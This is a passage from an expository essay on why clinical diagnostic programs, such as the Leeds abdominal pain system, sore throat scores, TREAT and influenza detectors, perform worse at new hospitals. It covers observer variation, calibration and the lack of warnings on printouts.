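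The largest test of the rule took place decades later. In *Large-Scale Validation of the Centor and McIsaac Scores*, Fine, Nizet and Mandl analysed data from 206,870 patients who visited a national chain of US retail clinics between 2006 and 2008. The Centor score is the four-item rule, and the McIsaac score adds age. About 55% of patients with a McIsaac score of 4 had the infection. The confidence intervals for both scores overlapped with those from earlier reports, and Fine and colleagues concluded that the scores were valid.

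This is good evidence that the probabilities were roughly right in a very different setting, but intervals overlap easily when the earlier studies were small. If an earlier study had found the infection in 22 of 40 patients with a certain score, its interval would run from 40% to 69%, and almost any plausible new result would overlap with it. The score could also have been too high at some clinics and too low at others, with the errors cancelling out in the national figures.

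A smaller study, *Validation and Modification of Streptococcal Pharyngitis Clinical Prediction Rules*, tested another rule, which Walsh and colleagues had published in 1975. Clinicians recorded five items without knowing the culture results, and the laboratory staff did not know the clinicians' findings. The study reported that a simplified version of the rule predicted the probability of a positive culture accurately, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71. If the investigators simplified the rule using the same patients, that would have made it look more accurate than it was. The infection rate was 24%, and its confidence interval implies a sample of only about 200 patients.

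The rule in this last study ranked patients only moderately well, even though its probabilities were accurate. A rule can be well calibrated without separating patients very well, just as a forecaster who predicts a 24% chance of rain every day is well calibrated where it rains on 24% of days.

A well-calibrated rule can still lead to bad decisions if a hospital also adopts the treatment policy that came with it. *Selective Testing for Streptococcal Pharyngitis in Adults* (DeNeef, 1987) used published accuracy figures to compare 21 ways of managing 1,000 hypothetical adults with sore throats. The best strategy for one physician could do poorly in another practice or for a physician with different goals. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid needless antibiotics should require a higher probability of infection before treating than one who mainly fears missing a case.

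### Infections and local bacteria

Aids that use laboratory results can also perform worse at a new hospital, even though a blood culture does not depend on how a doctor examines the patient, as bedside signs do. Zalounina and colleagues describe a 1997 test of an antibiotic aid from Rabin Medical Center in Israel. The aid outperformed physicians at its original hospital, but its performance deteriorated at a second one. Its developers said they had underestimated the need to adapt it. The bacteria that cause infections, and the antibiotics that kill them, differ between hospitals and even between departments of the same hospital. Even if the laboratory identifies a bacterium correctly, an aid that relies on last year's figures from another city may recommend the wrong drug.

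The same research group helped to build a successor, TREAT, to address this problem. Hospitals supplied their own figures for how common each bacterium was and which antibiotics worked against it. The developers kept most of the other probabilities fixed, including how often patients with a given severity of infection have a fever and how often a urinary infection causes pain in the side. They assumed that laboratory figures varied between hospitals but bedside findings did not, which is nearly the reverse of what the abdominal pain tests would suggest.

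In a retrospective trial at Aalborg Hospital in Denmark, TREAT chose antibiotics that would have worked in 89% of cases, compared with 61% for the doctors' initial choices. TREAT also improved the choice of antibiotics in a randomized trial at hospitals in Israel (Rabin), Germany (Freiburg) and Italy (Rome). These results show that the adapted program was useful, but they do not directly test the assumption about bedside findings. An error in how often patients have a fever may matter little if most of the benefit comes from knowing the local bacteria. Aalborg and Rabin were the developers' own institutions, so only Freiburg and Rome were new to the team.

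Two American health systems, UPMC and IH, each had a Bayesian program that detected influenza from clinical findings in emergency department notes. *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* reports that the two programs performed about equally well in their own health systems. In a rare two-way test, the investigators exchanged the programs without changing them. The UPMC program performed about as well as before, but the IH program did worse.

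The distance between the two hospitals cannot explain the difference in results, because it is the same in both directions. The programs had learned from different notes, and software that extracts findings from notes may miss expressions that were absent from the notes at its original hospital. Alternatively, one program may have relied on findings that both health systems recorded in similar ways. A single successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that a program from the receiving site would do equally well in the opposite direction.

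### Laboratory values and bedside signs

The jaundice and antibiotic aids also performed badly at new hospitals, so the loss was not limited to aids for abdominal pain. It is much less clear whether aids that use laboratory values or well-defined events transfer better.

| Aid | Main information used | Question | Result after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, 1983 | Patients' records | Cause of the stroke | Accurate compared with doctors and cheaper data |
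| Jaundice, London to Stockholm | Symptoms, signs and laboratory tests | Which of twelve groups | 49% correct |
| Coronary disease, Cleveland formula | Clinical findings and heart tests | Disease or no disease | Average errors of 5 to 10 points |
| Sore throat, Centor and McIsaac scores | A few symptoms and signs, sometimes age | Infection or no infection | Probabilities close to earlier reports |
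| Antibiotics, 1997 | Clinical data and local patterns of bacteria | Which treatment | Worse than at home |

The sore throat rules relied almost entirely on bedside information and transferred well, while the jaundice program used laboratory results and transferred badly. This is the opposite of what one would expect if laboratory values made an aid transfer well. The number of possible answers fits the results better. The sore throat and coronary aids had only two possible answers, and the jaundice program also did much better when it only had to separate medical from surgical cases. But a question with two answers is also easier at the original hospital, so a higher score after transfer does not necessarily mean a smaller loss.

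The jaundice study offers some support for laboratory values. Its investigators noted differences between the two cities mostly in symptoms that patients report, such as nausea and itching. Acute viral hepatitis, which the program never missed, usually produces a distinctive pattern in blood tests. But hepatitis may simply have been the easiest of the twelve diagnoses.

The aids in the table differ in disease, method and measure of success, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one kind of information. A better test would take the patients at both the developing and the receiving site and run the same program on them twice, once with only laboratory values and once with only symptoms and signs. The London and Stockholm teams had collected both kinds of information, so their records could have supported such a test.

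## How doctors record findings, and attempts to make programs portable

A doctor collects the symptoms and signs that a program uses, deciding what to ask, where to press and which boxes to tick on the form. Two doctors who examine the same patient often tick different boxes, a disagreement known as observer variation. The Leeds group measured observer variation among its own doctors and reduced it. Most later attempts to make programs portable either repeated that work across many hospitals or replaced the Leeds probabilities with others.

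### Agreement among the Leeds doctors

Besides dropping the items that clinicians interpreted too differently, the Leeds team wrote precise definitions for the rest, according to Hasman.

In *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis*, Gill, Leaper and colleagues (1973) compared the histories and examination findings that they themselves recorded in patients with abdominal pain. They disagreed as much as earlier, rather pessimistic studies had predicted. After they agreed on definitions, the disagreement fell quickly and considerably.

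Gill and colleagues also estimated that the remaining data errors led the program to a wrong diagnosis in at most 26 of 552 patients (4.7%). They concluded that errors in collecting data need not be the main cause of wrong diagnoses. But the program was right in 91.5% of what appear to be the same patients, so it made only about 47 wrong diagnoses. Faulty data could therefore explain up to 26 of the 47, even in a unit that had written its own definitions.

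Simple percentages make doctors look more consistent than they are, because two people who tick boxes carelessly will still match some of the time. Many studies therefore use a statistic called kappa, which allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each record guarding in 30% of patients, and their records match in 80% of patients. If each had ticked the box for a random 30% of patients, their records would still have matched in 58% (9% with both boxes ticked and 49% with both blank). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible, here 0.22 ÷ 0.42, or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

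Real doctors often do no better than that. In a much later study, pairs of clinicians examined children with possible appendicitis within an hour of each other, and their agreement was generally fair to moderate. Among the examination findings, two fairly crude observations had the highest kappas: pain on walking, jumping or coughing (0.54) and any abdominal tenderness (0.49).

Bjerregaard, Brynitz and colleagues (1983), in *The Reliability of Medical History and Physical Examination*, had four clinicians examine each of 40 randomly chosen patients with acute abdominal pain. The clinicians disagreed more about symptoms than about diagnoses. Doctors may reach the same diagnosis from a general impression and then fill in the form differently, but a program can use only what is on the form. The study's automatic system was less accurate and less precise than the clinicians. Its lower precision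 probably means that it often gave different diagnoses for the same patient when different doctors filled in the form. Bjerregaard and colleagues suggested that this might explain why computers were of limited value in diagnosis.

### Why the definitions worked at home

A Bayesian program can use a medically incorrect definition if doctors apply it the same way to the patients in the database and to new patients. If every doctor in Leeds had recorded guarding only in extreme cases, guarding would have been rare in both groups, and the program's probabilities would still have matched the new patients. A Leeds registrar who was unsure what a term meant could also ask the people who had defined it.

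Doctors at another hospital might agree with each other just as well but mean something different by the same term. If doctors at one hospital counted a flinch as guarding and doctors at the other did not, kappa could be 1 within each hospital, yet the two groups would disagree about every patient who only flinched. The receiving hospital would not discover this if it compared its doctors only with one another.

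How consistently doctors record a finding also affects how much weight a program should give it. Lindberg (1981), in *Effects of Observer Variation on Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis of Jaundice*, tried to allow for this in a program that used 14 findings to sort patients into four groups. He used kappa values from two earlier studies to estimate how often a second doctor would record each finding differently, and included these estimates in the calculation. He then tested the program on 61 patients, the same number that had supplied its data. It separated the groups as well as before, but its probabilities became too cautious.

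Spiegelhalter (1982), in *Comments on Lindberg's Correction for the Effects of Observer Variation*, showed that this correction is appropriate only when a program's users are less reliable than the doctors who created its database, because the counts of recorded findings already include those doctors' mistakes.

For example, suppose half of all patients have appendicitis, and guarding is present in 70% of them and 10% of the others. If the doctors who build the database get guarding wrong in one patient in ten, they will record it in 66% of patients with appendicitis and 18% of the others. A new patient with recorded guarding then has a 79% chance of appendicitis, which is the figure a program using these counts will give. The counts already include the doctors' mistakes, so correcting for them again would lower the figure to 72%, which is too low. But if doctors at a receiving site get guarding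 wrong in one patient in five, recorded guarding means only a 70% chance of appendicitis there, while the uncorrected program still gives 79%.

A correction like Lindberg's could therefore be wrong at the site where the program was developed but useful where doctors are less experienced. To apply it, a hospital would need to know how its doctors' mistakes compared with those at the original site, and few hospitals could find that out without bringing in some of the original doctors.

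The adjustment also assumes that someone has measured the difference. Hasman warned that different readings of the terms could make the Leeds program dangerous elsewhere, but he did not measure how far the meanings differed or describe any patient who came to harm. His commentary is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. He added that other hospitals used the program successfully, but had to do much additional work, such as training clinicians, to get the best from it.

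### Training and common forms

The Leeds group at first expected a new hospital to need little training. Horrocks (1974), in *A Computer-Aided Diagnostic System Using a Small Desk-Top Computer-Calculator*, described a version that cost less than £1,000 a year, took three to five minutes per diagnosis and was about 90% accurate for acute abdominal pain. She wrote that users could learn it within half an hour and that it had achieved some degree of "geographical compatibility".

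Doctors may need only half an hour to learn which keys to press, but in the 1975 Leeds study of new staff, the program took two months to become more accurate than unaided clinicians. Doctors in the 1986 trial said they had learned the forms in two or three days. Doctors probably feel comfortable with a form well before they apply its terms as its designers meant them. The best test of whether training closes that gap would be to have an experienced Leeds doctor examine the same patients as the trainees, before and after the training.

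Forms had improved doctors' own diagnoses in the 1986 trial, whether or not the program's probabilities fitted, and by 1990 de Dombal himself was putting less emphasis on the calculation. In *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, de Dombal (1990) drew on studies of nearly 100,000 patients and argued that computer aids could bring substantial benefits, mostly because they constantly encouraged doctors to do things right, a view close to Sutton's. He added that doctors can do things right only if they agree on what good practice is, and that establishing this internationally would take cooperation between countries.

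Even trained doctors may not have time to use the form carefully. Hasman says the desktop version takes five minutes per patient, which he considers far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. It would add 75 to 100 minutes to the day, and a doctor who rushes may stop following the definitions.

### Databases from many hospitals

The World Organisation of Gastroenterology sponsored an international survey of acute abdominal pain that used the same protocol at every centre. By 1986, the team analysing it in Leeds had received 10,682 cases and accepted 10,320, from more than 200 doctors at 26 centres in 17 countries. The doctors received the definitions in advance and recorded about 98% of the items, but they could still have understood some terms differently from colleagues abroad.

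One reason to pool patients is that a single hospital sees few with the rarer diseases. The surgical unit in Leeds had eight patients with pancreatitis in the eleven months of the 1971 trial. At that rate, it would have needed more than eleven years to see 100 cases.

Pooling also limits the worst mismatches. Suppose doctors record guarding in 40% of appendicitis cases at one hospital and 80% at another. Either hospital would be wrong by 40 percentage points if it used the other's figure, but by only 20 if it used a pooled figure of 60%. Pooled data are therefore a sensible choice for a hospital that does not know how it differs from others, though they may not fit any hospital well.

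Ikonen and colleagues in Finland and the team that ran the eight-centre British trial both used international data. Neither study shows whether pooling helped, because neither compared pooled data with data from Leeds alone on the same patients.

A European project coordinated by a group in Leeds tried to make the data themselves more uniform. CORDIS, the European Commission's public record of research projects, lists over 450 clinicians and scientists at 64 institutions in 19 countries as participants. They agreed on a minimum set of findings to collect, a definition for each finding, and criteria for diagnosing each disease. Shared criteria matter because hospitals can give the same illness different names, as the two Boston stroke services did. The project then translated its structured form into most major European languages.

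The participants had planned to collect at least 10,000 cases, enough to include 100 cases of every disease found in more than about 1% of patients, and they collected 15,000. CORDIS reports that diagnostic errors and unnecessary operations at participating institutions each fell by 40%, and burst appendices by half.

These improvements are large, but they were measured against either the institutions' own earlier results or national figures. Hospitals that volunteer for such a project may already be better than average, which would make the comparison with national figures too favourable. The before-and-after comparisons have the same weakness as those in Britain.

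The project also planned to run a program on every case and study how the new database affected the program's accuracy. That would have been a good test of whether common definitions make a program portable. However, the benefits that CORDIS lists are improvements in hospital care, which could all have happened without any improvement in the program's predictions.

### Retraining on local patients

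A hospital can also calculate the probabilities from its own patients. Local probabilities reflect both the hospital's patients and its doctors' habits, so nobody has to work out which of the two differs from Leeds. They raised accuracy in Staniland's Norwegian test and in the Stockholm test of the jaundice program, though in Stockholm only for the patients whose data had been used to calculate them.

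Moustakis and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they trained several methods on local patients from a series of 1,254 people with acute abdominal pain. The methods chose the right diagnosis in 43 to 48% of cases. The series is the same size as Kraemer's German one, so it may consist of the same patients.

The task was harder than in Leeds because there were 15 possible diagnoses instead of seven. Hasman notes that the Leeds program also got worse when its developers broadened its scope, for example to include gynaecological disorders. A longer list also leaves fewer patients to learn from for each disease. An even split of 1,254 patients would give 84 per diagnosis, and the rarer diseases must have had far fewer. If a hospital has seen 20 patients with a disease and recorded a finding in half of them, the finding's true frequency among patients with that disease could easily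 be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Because of these difficulties, the 48% is not directly comparable with the 91.8% from the 1971 trial. Still, if the only problem had been unsuitable probabilities from Leeds, training on local patients should have produced much better results.

More sophisticated methods might not have helped either. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* compared several approaches on 1,270 cases of abdominal pain that doctors suspected had a gynaecological cause. Allowing for relationships between findings did not significantly improve on Bayes' theorem with the independence assumption. The only serious alternative was nearest neighbours, which looks for earlier patients with similar findings and was at least as accurate. The paper recommended it for clinical use because it made the program more accountable. A doctor could, for instance, look at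 the earlier cases behind a diagnosis.

If several different methods reach about the same accuracy on the same records, the information in the records is probably limiting accuracy. Some of these diseases may cause nearly identical symptoms. The doctors may also have recorded findings too inconsistently to distinguish the diseases, which is plausible here because the investigators collected the cases retrospectively.

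Local probabilities also go out of date. At the rate of the 1971 trial, a surgical unit would need almost two years to collect 600 patients. By the time the database was ready, most of the junior doctors whose habits it reflected would have moved on. The unit would still need the common definitions, if only to keep one group of doctors consistent with the next.

### Exchanging the parts of a program

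Nolan and colleagues argued in 1991 that transferability results from a combination of more basic properties of a system. Besides medical factors, they listed technical ones, such as how developers obtain and represent medical knowledge and how well the database works with the part of the program that draws conclusions. They illustrated these factors with experiments that moved databases and programs between countries, and hoped the lessons would help developers plan for transfer from the start.

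Exchanging a program's parts one at a time is a good way to find out why it fails. In *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* (2017), Ye, Wagner and colleagues exchanged parts between the programs from UPMC in Pittsburgh and Intermountain Healthcare in Utah. Each program had two main parts. Text-reading software searched emergency department notes for findings such as cough and fever, and a Bayesian network then calculated the probability of influenza. Unlike the Leeds program, the network could allow for links between findings.

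The text-reading software played much the same role as the doctor who filled in the Leeds form. Two teams wrote its rules, each using 200 notes from its own site. They worked from the same list of 79 findings with the same definitions but were not allowed to communicate. The networks learned their probabilities from more than 40,000 visits at each site.

Ye and colleagues tested the programs on about 421,000 later visits, which included 1,000 confirmed cases of influenza. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for separating these cases from all other patients.

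| Version of the program | Utah program, moved to Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh program, moved to Utah |
|---|---|---|
| At its original site | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Moved without changes | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Moved, with probabilities relearned from local patients | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Moved, with the receiving site's text-reading software | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Almost all of the loss was in one direction. When the Pittsburgh program was moved to Utah, it fell from 0.95 to 0.94 but still did as well as the local program. That drop was too large to be likely by chance, but it hardly matters in practice.

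Replacing the Utah program's text-reading software helped, but relearning its probabilities from Pittsburgh patients did not. Many of the original software's rules applied only to particular sections of a note, and Pittsburgh doctors probably divided their notes differently. In an unpublished check, the software picked up only 53% of the findings in Pittsburgh notes, and new probabilities could not make up for the findings it missed.

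In Utah, replacing the Pittsburgh software with the local software made the results worse. Ye and colleagues concluded that the results depended on how accurately the software read the notes, regardless of which site it came from.

The Pittsburgh software also had a serious fault in that it never found the patient's highest temperature in the notes at either site. The program still transferred well, because its probabilities came from findings that the same software had extracted, so it did not depend on that temperature. Similarly, an odd definition of guarding would not harm transfer if every doctor at both hospitals used it.

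A broader analysis of the same data makes the case against relearning less clear. Across many combinations of software, probabilities and patients, networks with local probabilities had an average area of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for those with probabilities from the other site. Ye and colleagues explained the apparent contradiction by noting that relearning in Pittsburgh had relied on the poor Utah software, while the Pittsburgh program was already so good in Utah that it had little room to improve. They recommended both accurate software and local probabilities. Their recommendation fits the numbers, but an average over many combinations cannot show how much a particular hospital would gain.

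Older studies could not separate these effects as well. Staniland's team changed the probabilities in Norway but kept the findings that the doctors had already recorded, because they could not have a Leeds registrar examine the same patients at the same moment. Ye and colleagues could run two versions of their software on the same note, keeping the patient and the probabilities the same. But they could not change the doctor who wrote the note. If doctors in the two cities asked different questions or used "fever" differently, both versions of the software would have worked from the same biased record.

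The study's definition of influenza also contributed to the high scores. A patient counted as a case only after a positive laboratory test, and all four networks could use a mention of a positive test in the notes. It was much harder to tell influenza from similar illnesses in patients who had tested negative. On that task, the Utah program's score fell from 0.70 in Utah to 0.62 in Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh program scored 0.77 in Pittsburgh and 0.75 in Utah, a difference that could be due to chance.

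Those results assume that all of a patient's notes are available at once. In Utah, only 38% of patients had a first note in the system on the day they arrived, compared with 60% in Pittsburgh. Using only the notes available that day, the Pittsburgh program scored 0.65 in Utah, compared with 0.80 in Pittsburgh and 0.74 for Utah's own program. A day later, when 94% of the Utah patients had a note, the Pittsburgh program scored 0.92 there.

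## Why the programs gave no warning

A hospital can retrain a program, agree on definitions or replace faulty software only after someone notices that the program works poorly there. The Leeds printout did little to help doctors notice. It gave a probability for each disease on a fixed list, and the calculation did not take the patient's location into account, so a doctor at a hospital where the program worked poorly would have received the same kind of page as a doctor in Leeds.

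### Probabilities that always add up to 100%

These programs used Bayes' theorem to compare the listed diseases only with one another. Suppose two diseases, A and B, are equally common, and a patient has a combination of findings that occurs in 2 in a billion patients with A and 1 in 10 billion with B. The combination is 20 times as likely under A, so the odds are 20 to 1 and the program prints a probability of 95% for A.

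The program would print 95% for disease A if the findings occurred in 20% of patients with A and 1% of patients with B. It would print the same figure if the findings were almost unknown in both diseases but still 20 times as common in A. In the first case, the patient would resemble many earlier patients with A, and the doctor could reasonably rely on the figure. In the second, the findings suggest something else, such as a third disease, a mistake in filling in the form, or a doctor who uses the form's terms in an unusual way.

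The program calculates P(S), the overall frequency of the findings, which could distinguish the two patients. P(S) is about 10% for the ordinary patient and about 1 in a billion for the strange one. But the program uses it only as a divisor, to make the probabilities add up to 100%, so the result doesn't show whether P(S) was large or small.

Printing P(S) would not have solved the problem, because on a long form even a typical patient's exact combination of answers is improbable. If a form has thirty yes-or-no items, each present in half of all patients and independent of the others, every possible combination has a probability of about 1 in a billion. If each item is instead present in only 10% of patients with a disease, a typical patient has three of them, and that exact combination has a probability of about 1 in 17,000. For a patient with nine of them, the probability is about 1 in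 9 billion. The same value of P(S) can therefore be normal on one form and alarming on another. To interpret it, a doctor would need to know its usual values for patients with the disease.

### Patients whose disease is not on the list

Eight of the 304 patients in the 1971 Leeds trial had diseases other than the seven the program could diagnose. These diseases included bleeding ovarian cysts, a perforated cancer of the lower bowel and a ruptured haematoma (a collection of blood) of the spleen, all of which needed urgent surgery. The program could only divide 100% probability among its seven diagnoses, which included non-specific pain. A high probability of non-specific pain would be dangerously reassuring for such a patient.

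Hasman points out that because the list of diseases was limited, a clinician had to judge whether to enter a patient. This is a weak safeguard, since a doctor would have to recognize a bleeding ovarian cyst, for example, to have a reason to leave the patient out, and would then hardly need the program. The developers had also written a routine for patients whose correct diagnosis ranked second, but it could not help if the correct diagnosis was missing from the list.

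Two other patients in the trial never got a computer diagnosis, because the clinicians could not agree on the findings. The developers wrote that the system had "failed safe", but the program itself had not detected a problem. If only one doctor had examined each patient, as often happens at night, there would have been no disagreement, and the program would have produced probabilities from whatever that doctor wrote down.

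One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. In the example of diseases A and B, if "something else" has a prior of 2% and the findings occur in 1 in 10 million of the patients it covers, A's probability drops from 95% to 32%, and "something else" gets 66%. That would be a useful warning, but the 1 in 10 million is invented, and a real figure would be hard to obtain. The category would cover conditions as different as ovarian cysts and ruptured spleens, and a database built from listed diseases contains no such patients to count. A receiving hospital with more gynaecological emergencies than Leeds would also need a different prior for the category.

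### Related findings counted more than once

Under the independence assumption, each finding multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the doctor has recorded. Statisticians call the logarithm of this amount the weight of evidence. The weights add up, so a program needs to store only one number for each finding and disease. As the earlier example of tenderness and guarding showed, two related findings can inflate a probability, and the error grows when more items on the form describe much the same thing.

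Suppose that half of all patients have appendicitis, and that an inflamed abdominal lining is detectable in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those without it. The form may have one item about this inflammation, or several whose answers always agree. The table gives the resulting probabilities of appendicitis.

| Items on the form for the same sign | Printed when all are present | Correct | Printed when all are absent | Correct |
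|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 75% | 33% | 33% |
| Two | 90% | 75% | 20% | 33% |
| Three | 96% | 75% | 11% | 33% |
| Four | 99% | 75% | 6% | 33% |

With four items, the program prints a 99% probability of appendicitis for a group of patients in which a quarter do not have it. It prints 6% for a group in which a third have it. Real signs overlap only partly, so the errors in practice would be smaller than in this example.

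A program that pushes its probabilities towards the extremes already does so at the site where it was developed, so moving it does not create the fault. But the fault can make a move more dangerous, because a middling probability is the only sign of doubt that can appear on the printout, and it appears less often with such a program.

The problem was well known. *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis* (Charniak, 1983) reported that most researchers in medical artificial intelligence had rejected Bayesian statistics. They thought a pure version needed an impossible number of probabilities, and that the only way to avoid this was to make "absurd statistical independence assumptions".

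Some methods fell between these extremes. In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher estimated probabilities from the hospital records of patients with acute abdominal pain in nine diagnostic groups. They did not assume that symptoms were independent, but noted that most methods then in use still did. In *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems*, Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones (1984) used logistic discrimination for a problem in gastroenterology. Dawid had recommended this type of method for a different reason, the way hospitals select their patients.

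Logistic discrimination estimates the weights of all the findings together. If two findings always agree, they share the weight that one of them would have had alone, so the program in the example prints 75% instead of 90%. But the weights reflect how findings overlap in the patients who supplied the data. If doctors at one hospital always record tenderness and guarding together but doctors at another treat them as separate signs, the weights may need to be estimated again.

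The simpler method has nevertheless remained in use. *Enhancing ontology-driven diagnostic reasoning with a symptom-dependency-aware Naïve Bayes classifier* describes its use in GIDEON, a program for diagnosing infectious diseases, and warns that symptoms can be strongly correlated.

### Checks on the stated probabilities

The direct way to find overconfidence is to compare stated probabilities with actual outcomes. Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978), in *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, worked out how to do this for diagnostic programs. They called calibration "reliability" and offered statistics to measure departures from perfect reliability, along with tests of whether a departure could be due to chance.

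A simplified version of such a check can be done by addition. If a program's probabilities for its first-choice diagnoses add up to 184 over 200 patients, it should be right in about 184 of them. If it is right in only 160, its probabilities are too high, even though an accuracy of 80% might look acceptable in a trial report.

Hilden and colleagues illustrated their methods with data on the acute abdomen. Their paper cites the Copenhagen test of the Leeds system, led by Bjerregaard, and the data probably came from that test. Methods for checking a transferred program's probabilities therefore existed by 1978, and at least one team that had tested the Leeds program abroad knew how to use them.

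Besides overconfidence, researchers looked for "size bias", in which a program diagnoses common diseases too often. Small samples can cause it. Suppose a finding occurs in 20% of patients with pancreatitis, but the database contains only eight such patients. There is a 17% chance that none of the eight had the finding. If the program then stores the finding's frequency as zero, it will rule out pancreatitis in every future patient who has it. Out of twenty findings like this one, three or four would probably be stored as zero. This would hardly ever happen for appendicitis, which has ten times as many patients in the database.

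The 1971 trial permits a rough check of whether the Leeds program's probabilities were too high at its home hospital. The program gave the final diagnosis an average probability of 84.7% over the 304 patients. If this average counts the ten patients without a possible computer diagnosis as zero, the program's probabilities for the 279 patients it diagnosed correctly averaged at most 92%. It chose the wrong listed disease in another 15. Even if it had given each of those wrong choices a probability of 100%, its first choices would have averaged about 93% across these 294 patients, and 95% of those choices were correct. If the average leaves out the ten patients, the probabilities of its first choices were lower still.

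Despite the independence assumption, the program was not overconfident on average for Leeds patients with listed diseases. But it may have been overconfident when it printed 99% and underconfident when it printed 70%. The 84.7% figure is poor evidence for the developers' view that the right disease usually came second when the program was wrong, because it includes 279 patients whom the program diagnosed correctly.

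### Flagging unusual patients

A program could warn doctors when a patient's findings do not resemble those of any listed disease. It would calculate the probability of the findings under the leading diagnosis and compare it with the probabilities calculated for earlier patients with that disease. If only one in a hundred of those patients had findings as improbable, the program would print a caution beside the diagnosis. The field had some familiarity with the idea. By 1976, Hilden and Bjerregaard had published a paper called "Computer-Aided Diagnosis and the Atypical Case".

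The comparison with earlier patients also deals with overlapping findings. If five signs each occur in 20% of patients and always come together, the program would calculate the probability of all five as 0.03%, when it is really 20%. That number alone would make every textbook case look unusual, but the program would not flag a new one because earlier textbook cases would have the same low number.

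This kind of warning would probably have caught some patients with unlisted diseases, but not those whose disease resembles a listed one, such as a woman whose ectopic pregnancy looks like appendicitis. With a limit of one in a hundred, it would also wrongly flag about three patients with listed diseases each year at a unit like the one in Leeds. Doctors who see few true alarms may learn to ignore them all.

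The main weakness of a check for unusual cases after a transfer is that nearly every patient may look typical. If appendicitis is rarer at the new hospital, patients with and without it still have the usual findings. If staff there record guarding more loosely, the resulting forms look much like those of patients who really have guarding. The program's prior and conditional probabilities can therefore both be wrong even though no individual form looks unusual.

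A hospital could look for such changes in its patients as a group, before anyone knows the final diagnoses. If a program fits the hospital's patients, the average probability it prints for appendicitis should be close to the prior it uses. The earlier example with one invented finding, moved from Leeds to London, shows that this check is promising but has a weakness.

| Hospital and assumption | Average printed probability of appendicitis | Actual share with appendicitis |
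|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 28% | 28% |
| London, prior changed only | 18% | 6.5% |
| London, looser recording as well | 24% | 6.5% |

When only the prior changes, the average falls from 28% to 18%, which should prompt an investigation. When doctors also record the finding more loosely, the average rises to 24% and the program appears to fit better, even though its probabilities for patients with the finding are less accurate. Counting how often doctors record each finding can have the same weakness, because fewer patients with appendicitis and looser recording change the count in opposite directions.

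### Comparing predictions with final diagnoses

A hospital would find most of the faults that these checks miss if it compared the printouts with its patients' eventual diagnoses. Rogers and colleagues included this comparison in their plan of a typical system. An independent diagnosis from the most reliable source available would show whether the computer had been right, and the confirmed case would then go into the database. They called such a system self-correcting.

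Adding local patients would correct the stored frequencies slowly. If a hospital starts with data on 600 patients from Leeds and adds 300 of its own in a year, two-thirds of the data will still come from Leeds. If a finding occurs in 10% of the Leeds patients with some disease and 20% of the local ones, the stored frequency would be about 13%, assuming the disease is equally common in both groups.

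A hospital needs many patients to detect a fault in a program. Suppose only 75% of the diagnoses to which a program assigns a 90% probability are correct. A hospital that checks ten of them might find seven correct, but a perfectly calibrated program would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. If the hospital checks forty and finds thirty correct, chance is a poor explanation, since a calibrated program would do that badly or worse only about once in 200 tries. For a disease with a few cases a year, the check could take longer than the doctors stay in their posts.

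The US Navy had an extreme form of this difficulty. *An Evaluation of a Computer Based Medical Diagnostic/Information System for Nuclear Submarines*, by Ryack, Henderson and colleagues, described an adaptation of de Dombal's program for corpsmen, which the Navy was evaluating in its hospitals and aboard submarines. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain*, a report from the Navy's submarine medical laboratory, called a rigorous trial necessary for medical safety but described the outlook for one as "gray because of insufficient case reporting".

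Even a hospital with plenty of patients may lack reliable final diagnoses. If the program and the doctor both decide that a patient has non-specific pain, and the patient is sent home but later goes to another hospital with a burst appendix, the first hospital's records may still count the program as correct. The printout can also influence the diagnosis later used to judge the program. The Leeds team hid the program's results from doctors in 1971, but a hospital that uses a program to help its doctors cannot do this.

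That leaves the doctor's judgement as the immediate safeguard. A doctor who strongly disagrees with a printout may well have noticed a real problem, but doctors can be overconfident too. Hasman describes a study of emergency department residents who were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, although fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. He concluded that doctors will not use a program to check decisions they consider almost certain. A hospital that relied on disagreement between doctor and computer would get no warning when nobody consulted the computer or when both made the same mistake.

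### Whether anyone observed the silence

The claim that the programs gave no warning at receiving sites is mainly an inference from how they worked. Within its limits, the inference is strong, because a calculation that uses only the patient's findings and stored frequencies cannot show that the frequencies are wrong for the hospital unless someone adds a separate check.

It is less certain that the programs gave high probabilities to their wrong diagnoses. The results from Norway, Germany and Scotland show how often the leading diagnosis was correct but omit the probabilities beside it. The program in Germany missed 99 cases of appendicitis, but the counts don't show whether it gave most of them, say, a 45% chance of appendicitis or a 1% chance. A figure of 45% would have conveyed some doubt, and a careful surgeon would have kept the disease in mind, whereas 1% would have been seriously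 misleading.

Investigators could settle this by publishing the probabilities a transferred program gave for the patients it misdiagnosed, both at the new hospital and at its original one.

### Later hospital models

Electronic records have made it much easier to compare predictions with outcomes, but someone still has to make the comparison. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model sold by Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems. The model, which many hospitals were already using, scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

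In 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the sepsis model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that its developer had reported. At the threshold tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

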